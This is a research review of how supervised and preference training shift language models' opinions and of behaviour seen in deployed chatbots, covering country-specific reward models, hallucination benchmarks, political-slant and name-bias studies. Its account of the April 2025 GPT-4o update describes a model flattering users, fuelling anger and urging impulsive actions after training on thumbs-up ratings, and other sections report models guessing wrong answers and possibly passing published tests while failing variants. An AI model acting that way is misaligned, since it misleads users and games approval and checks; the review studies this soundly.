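The survey experiment deliberately set opposing opinions against each other, which preference data collected for general use rarely do. Bhatia and colleagues tested the consequences by tracking whether models' answers to 550 questions on 11 contested topics supported, opposed or stayed neutral on each topic as training progressed. The questions came from PRISM, the dataset with raters in 75 countries.

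SFT had a large and early effect. In a small Llama, training on WildChat shifted answers about immigration 38 percentage points towards neutral, and training on Alpaca shifted them 15 points towards support. The WildChat shift came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Both shifts matched the most common stance in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and in a sample of these, 62% were refusals. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive. Older OpenAI models had written the answers in both datasets, so the opinions the new models picked up came from those models, not directly from raters.

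Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, Anthropic's human comparisons and UltraFeedback, which contains a language model's ratings. They report "minimal to no" change in the models' opinions. That description fits their results on abortion better than those on climate action. On abortion, no share moved by more than 13 points in the UltraFeedback runs, but support for climate action rose by up to 27 points.

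Most of the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone and style. A rater who supports immigration and one who opposes it may well choose the same answer from such a pair, because neither answer offends either of them and one is clearer.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained models to prefer the supportive answers, then repeated the training with the preferences reversed. They did this with DPO, PPO (a common form of reinforcement learning with a reward model) and SimPO (a variant of DPO that does not measure changes against the starting model). The first figure in each cell is the rise in support after training to prefer supportive answers, and the second is the rise in opposition after training to prefer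 opposing ones. Both are in percentage points, for the Llama model trained with SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | DPO | SimPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +84 / +90 | +43 / 0 | −1 / +1 |
| Climate action | +44 / +57 | +24 / +2 | +5 / +4 |
| Immigration | +53 / +46 | +15 / +2 | 0 / +8 |

Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions greatly when the two answers in a pair express different ones. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between algorithms to what each one optimizes. PPO, for example, penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. The training settings may also have contributed, because DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 20 times that of the other two algorithms. PPO did not always preserve the starting opinions. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca beforehand, it raised opposition to immigration by 37 points. However,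 the paper gives identical figures for Llama and Qwen in this case, so one set is probably an error.

### How the three results fit together

These results are compatible because replacing one group of raters with another changes much more of the data in the survey experiment than it does when raters compare pairs of answers. For example, 1,000 answer pairs about immigration might include only 50 with opposing positions. If one group prefers the pro-immigration answer in 60% of those 50 pairs and another does so in 40%, replacing the second group with the first would raise the number of pro-immigration choices from 20 to 30, a change of 10 pairs out of 1,000. In the survey experiment, the same replacement would change every example, because each group had a fixed answer to each question and the two groups' answers always differed.

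In Ali and colleagues' experiment, the answers varied a lot in toxicity and tone, so the ratings contained a clear signal and training greatly reduced toxicity. But women and men mostly agreed about which answers were worse, as did liberals and conservatives, so using one group's ratings instead of the other's changed the result only slightly.

The 50 contested pairs could still have a disproportionate effect, because the other 950 contain no information about which side to take and so may do little to counteract them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, adding general task data to the opinion questions did not remove the amplification. The earlier calculation, in which the answer preferred by a 30% minority almost disappeared, applies to contested pairs like these, which are rare in ordinary preference data.

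The experiments also consistently show that SFT matters most when developers do not deliberately create a contrast. A second round of SFT could reset a lean that DPO left in place, and SFT on general-purpose data moved opinions more than the preference training that followed. The people or models that write example answers therefore probably have more influence on an assistant's opinions than the people who compare answers later.

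Researchers could test this explanation more directly by sorting real pairs of answers on political subjects by how much the positions in each pair differ. Two groups would rate the same pairs, and a separate model would be trained on each group's ratings. If this explanation is right, the two groups' models should differ clearly when trained on pairs with contrasting positions and hardly at all when trained on the other pairs.

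### Reward models for different countries

One way to represent more people is to train a separate reward model for each group. Elle found that simply telling a reward model whose views to represent was mostly ineffective. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) instead trained reward models on PRISM ratings from seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa.

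They began with a general reward model and removed the pairs on which it agreed with a country's raters, since these taught it nothing specific to the country. This left between a third and a half of the data. They then gave each remaining pair a weight, which falls as the disagreement grows:

weight = exp((general score of preferred answer − general score of rejected answer) ÷ c)

The maximum weight is 1, and the constant c controls how quickly it falls. With c = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the general model scored the raters' preferred answer one point below the rejected one, and 0.05 if it scored it three points below. Oh and colleagues reason that small disagreements reflect subtle cultural differences, while large ones are more likely to be mistakes or extreme preferences.

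The table shows how often each version predicted the raters' choices, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only choices that distinguished a country from the others.

| Reward model | All choices | Distinctive choices |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | not reported |
| Trained on all of a country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Trained only on disagreements, without weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
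| Trained on disagreements, with weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 7 points comes from one country, Mexico. On average, the best version was only 1.3 points more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way on all of a country's ratings, and it was hardly any better at predicting distinctive choices. The version that predicted those best did worse than chance on the country's choices as a whole, so learning what sets a country apart conflicted with predicting its people's everyday preferences.

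Separate reward models built on the same language model may also inherit its biases. A reward model's preferences may not carry over to the assistant trained with it. Ryan and colleagues found that Starling did not adopt its reward model's ranking of countries.

### Principles drafted by the public

Developers can also include a wider range of opinions by changing who writes the principles that a model uses to judge answers. Opinions enter training through these principles as well as through the judging model's tendencies. Ali and colleagues criticize Constitutional AI, an early method that uses such principles, for bypassing human disagreement by fixing the principles in advance.

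Letting the public draft the principles would answer the complaint that a few employees decide for everyone, but people would still disagree. The organizers would have to choose who takes part, how much support a principle needs, and what to do with proposals that divide the participants. If they kept only widely supported principles, such as "be respectful", judgments in difficult cases would depend on how the judging model interprets "respectful", and the model's biases might then matter more than the public's opinions.

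Two sets of principles can read very differently and still lead a judge to prefer the same answer in almost every pair. Training on those preferences will then produce almost the same assistant. Before any training, researchers could test for this with little compute by counting how often the judge's choice changes when one set is swapped for the other.

### Balance as a value choice

All of these methods need a definition of fair representation, which can't be derived from the data. In the survey experiment, a model counts as balanced when it agrees equally with both groups. This seems natural for Democrats and Republicans, but for religion it gives evangelical Protestants as much weight as all other Americans combined. Weighting groups by population would be more democratic in one sense, but would leave small groups with little influence. A model balanced by party could still agree much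 more with college graduates than with people who left education after high school.

Oh and colleagues instead use a general reward model as the reference point and give less weight to opinions far from it. They say they don't assume this model is correct, but a country's most unusual preferences still count least. Some of those preferences may be rating errors or prejudices, but others may be views that a national reward model is supposed to represent.

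Representing the public can also conflict with other goals, such as reducing toxicity. Given the results of Ali and colleagues' experiment, a developer who wanted the lowest toxicity score would train only on women's ratings, while one who wanted to represent the public would include men's ratings and accept a slightly higher score. Better data could help developers measure this difference, but not decide which goal should take priority.

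## What has been observed in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' ratings of its responses, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. This is a clear public case of human feedback changing a commercial chatbot's behavior.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. After the update, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April, its answers endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, according to OpenAI, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

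The tests before launch missed the problem partly because they measured user approval, which the model had been trained to win. OpenAI tries out candidate models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other statistics, and this model did well. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

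On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed GPT‑4o's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give testers' impressions more weight. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

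The evidence that the buttons were responsible is suggestive but incomplete. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the rollback removed all of these changes at once. OpenAI published no comparison between two versions that differed only in the new reward. Still, the outcome fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about training on users' own ratings.

The case is weak evidence about hallucination because OpenAI described flattery and emotional validation, and reported no change in factual errors. A model that agrees too readily will confirm some false beliefs, such as a user's claim that Fleming worked in Oxford, but it may do no worse when a user asks where he worked. Asking the old and new versions both kinds of question would have distinguished these effects.

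Flattery also appeared outside this update. Cheng (2026) reports in *Science* that when people asked for personal advice, AI models endorsed their actions 49% more often than human respondents did. This figure is relative, so if people endorsed 40% of the actions, the models would endorse about 60%. In tests through the chat interface, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and less likely to reinforce delusions, though ChatGPT-5 still did both to a substantial degree.

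### How often current models guess

Models can answer many more factual questions correctly than they could a year ago, but many still guess when they lack the answer. Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience test measures both. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses a point for each wrong one, and gets zero for abstaining. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

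The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. These are its best results:

| Measure | Share of what | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Right minus wrong, out of all questions | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |
| Accuracy | Right, out of all questions | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |
| Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

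Fable's two scores imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 ÷ 21 = 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Fable answers the most questions correctly, but when it fails to give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not. The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model that small can't answer many of the questions correctly, so it must decline nearly all the rest.

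When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which still used the original questions, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model at 57%. Fable scored 79% on a harder set, so the improvement is larger than the 22-point difference. Leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement, because 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the unpublished ones.

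Models of similar general ability differ enormously in how often they guess. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, lists these hallucination rates from the original version:

| Model | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |

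GLM-5.2 scored only 4 points below GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, but its hallucination rate was a third as high. With an accuracy of 57%, GPT-5.5 would have given false answers to about 37% of all the questions. The blog post attributes the high rate to training on large amounts of factual text, but gives no evidence that rules out other possible causes, such as post-training that never rewards "I don't know". Such a large difference between models of similar ability suggests that developers can reduce guessing without first having to make models more knowledgeable.

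### Long answers with sources

Short questions are a poor test of the detailed, referenced answers that lawyers or researchers might ask for. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested such answers with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model playing the user asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the source and read its full text where it could.

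A claim counted as a hallucination if its cited source did not exist or did not support it. For example, one answer cited the real SimpleQA paper but said its questions were time-sensitive, when the paper requires the opposite. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented software packages, functions and installation commands.

The first three columns of the table show the share of checked claims that were hallucinated, while the programming column shows the share of responses with at least one invented item.

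| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 79% | 73% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| The same, with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| The same, with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

These rates include true claims attached to the wrong paper, so they don't mean that most of what Opus 4.5 wrote was false. Without web search, a model will often reproduce a finding correctly but cite the wrong source. On research questions, web search reduced the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Opus was therefore better at finding real papers than at describing them correctly.

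The judge agreed with two human checkers on 97% of decisions about whether a reference was correct, but on only 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. These figures come from just over 120 claims about research, so the absolute rates are rough. The models also date from 2025, and the models that lead AA-Omniscience may do considerably better.

In the domains that required citations, hallucination increased as the conversation went on, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, hallucination decreased, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

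Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure artworks and papers, some real and some made up. The models were more likely to guess about the real ones and abstain on the made-up ones. The real items may appear in a model's training text just enough to make a guess worthwhile, while the made-up ones don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues' account of right-or-wrong scoring would predict this pattern.

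### Old weaknesses in new models

Many of the faults that earlier researchers measured have faded. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of that period. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger.

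Some findings about chatbots are out of date, including those on invented references. In 2023, 55% of the citations in literature reviews written by ChatGPT were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. Hallucinations in specialized fields and invented software packages had become less common but had not disappeared.

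Six of the study's eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the one most closely tied to factual error, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. The one that grew was praise that follows the user's taste, as when a model rates an essay more highly because the user likes it. News reports took a bleaker message from these results. Губайловский, in the Russian article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), lists sycophancy among the faults that grew, which is a broader claim than the study supports.

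The 50 findings are not a random sample of faults, because researchers tend to publish and cite large effects. Some of these effects would look smaller on a second test even if the models had not changed. Developers also read these papers and may train against the exact failures described, so a new model could pass the published test and still fail a variation of it.

Errors can also remain in published papers after the models that made them have been replaced. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in papers from 2025 were hallucinated. They were most common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. These counts depend on which models people used and whether they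 checked the output, so they measure the errors that reached readers rather than any model's error rate.

### How companies and users judge political slant

The two best-known company tests found little political bias, but each company designed its own test and used AI models as judges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as its own or covering only one side. GPT-5's own answers showed about 30% less bias than those of earlier models. The models' answers were less neutral when prompts were strongly liberal than when they were strongly conservative.

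OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of conversations were political, up to 1% of political answers could show bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political sides, an approach similar to the one Phan and colleagues used later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model treated both sides alike. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as doing so in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic's models did not score highest, which is some reassurance that the judge did not favor them, but it could still miss biases it shares with the models it grades.

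*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a leftward slant, so partisan suspicion can't fully explain the result. Asking the models to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted.

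These results can all be correct, because users judged how an answer came across, while Anthropic's judge compared how a model treated two requests. A model could help both sides equally and still sound left-leaning when asked directly about gun control. Perceived slant also isn't always a fault, since an accurate answer may suit one party. The users rated models released before GPT-5, so their ratings may not hold for the newer models in the company tests.

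Some leanings don't fit a left-right scale. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it was already in force, but only about 34% when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal. Recipe and home heating advice showed no clear bias of this kind. A test that scored answers only as left or right could miss this effect, because favoring existing policies would help left-wing policies in some countries and right-wing ones in others.

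### Answers to users with different names

OpenAI has an advantage over outside researchers in studying demographic bias because it can study real conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT requests and generated answers for users whose names suggested different genders or ethnic groups. A second language model compared the answers so that no person had to read private chats. People who checked its judgements on public prompts usually agreed with it about gender stereotypes, but less often about racial ones.

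Overall, the quality of the answers did not differ by the user's name. Harmful stereotypes linked to the user's name appeared in about one response in a thousand, and more often in open-ended tasks such as storytelling. In one example, when asked for "ECE" project ideas, an older model suggested early childhood education projects to a user with a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects to a user with a man's name. Users with typically female names also received slightly friendlier and simpler answers on average.

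Eloundou and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it reduced harmful stereotypes. This is better evidence about training than a comparison of two released products, but the reward combined several goals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings. The study covers how a chatbot treats the person using it. A chatbot might treat a user called Maria well but still write a biased reference when she asks for one about someone else.

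Outside audits of newer models show only part of how bias has changed. Queen and Zou found that social biases had generally weakened, and that models no longer refused to answer much more often in Arabic than in English. Губайловский reports that one stereotype, the description of Black women as "resilient", lasted more than three years. Yin found bias in the references that models invented, which disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the standardized data needed to track fairness over time does not exist, so nobody can yet draw a trend line for demographic bias like the one for AA-Omniscience.

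### Why released chatbots reveal so little about feedback

Almost none of these observations can be traced to the raters, because companies seldom publish their preference data or say who supplied it. OpenAI disclosed its use of the thumbs-up signal only after a public failure. If GPT-5.5 guesses three times as often as GLM-5.2, the reason could be careless raters, a reward that gives nothing for abstaining, or a deliberate choice to make the model more forthcoming.

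Comparing one release with the next may not reveal why a chatbot's behaviour changed. In the year before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, each combining changes that it had often tested separately. Its own account suggests that changes which looked harmless individually did damage together, so even a list of the changes might not identify the cause. Outsiders may not know that anything has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested the same model access point twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed.

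Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, call for continuous monitoring so that the public can understand how AI systems affect politics. Repeated tests would catch sudden shifts and show roughly when they happened, but not whether feedback caused them. OpenAI could test the effect of the thumbs-up signal by training one copy of a model with it and one without, counting false statements as well as flattery, and publishing both results.
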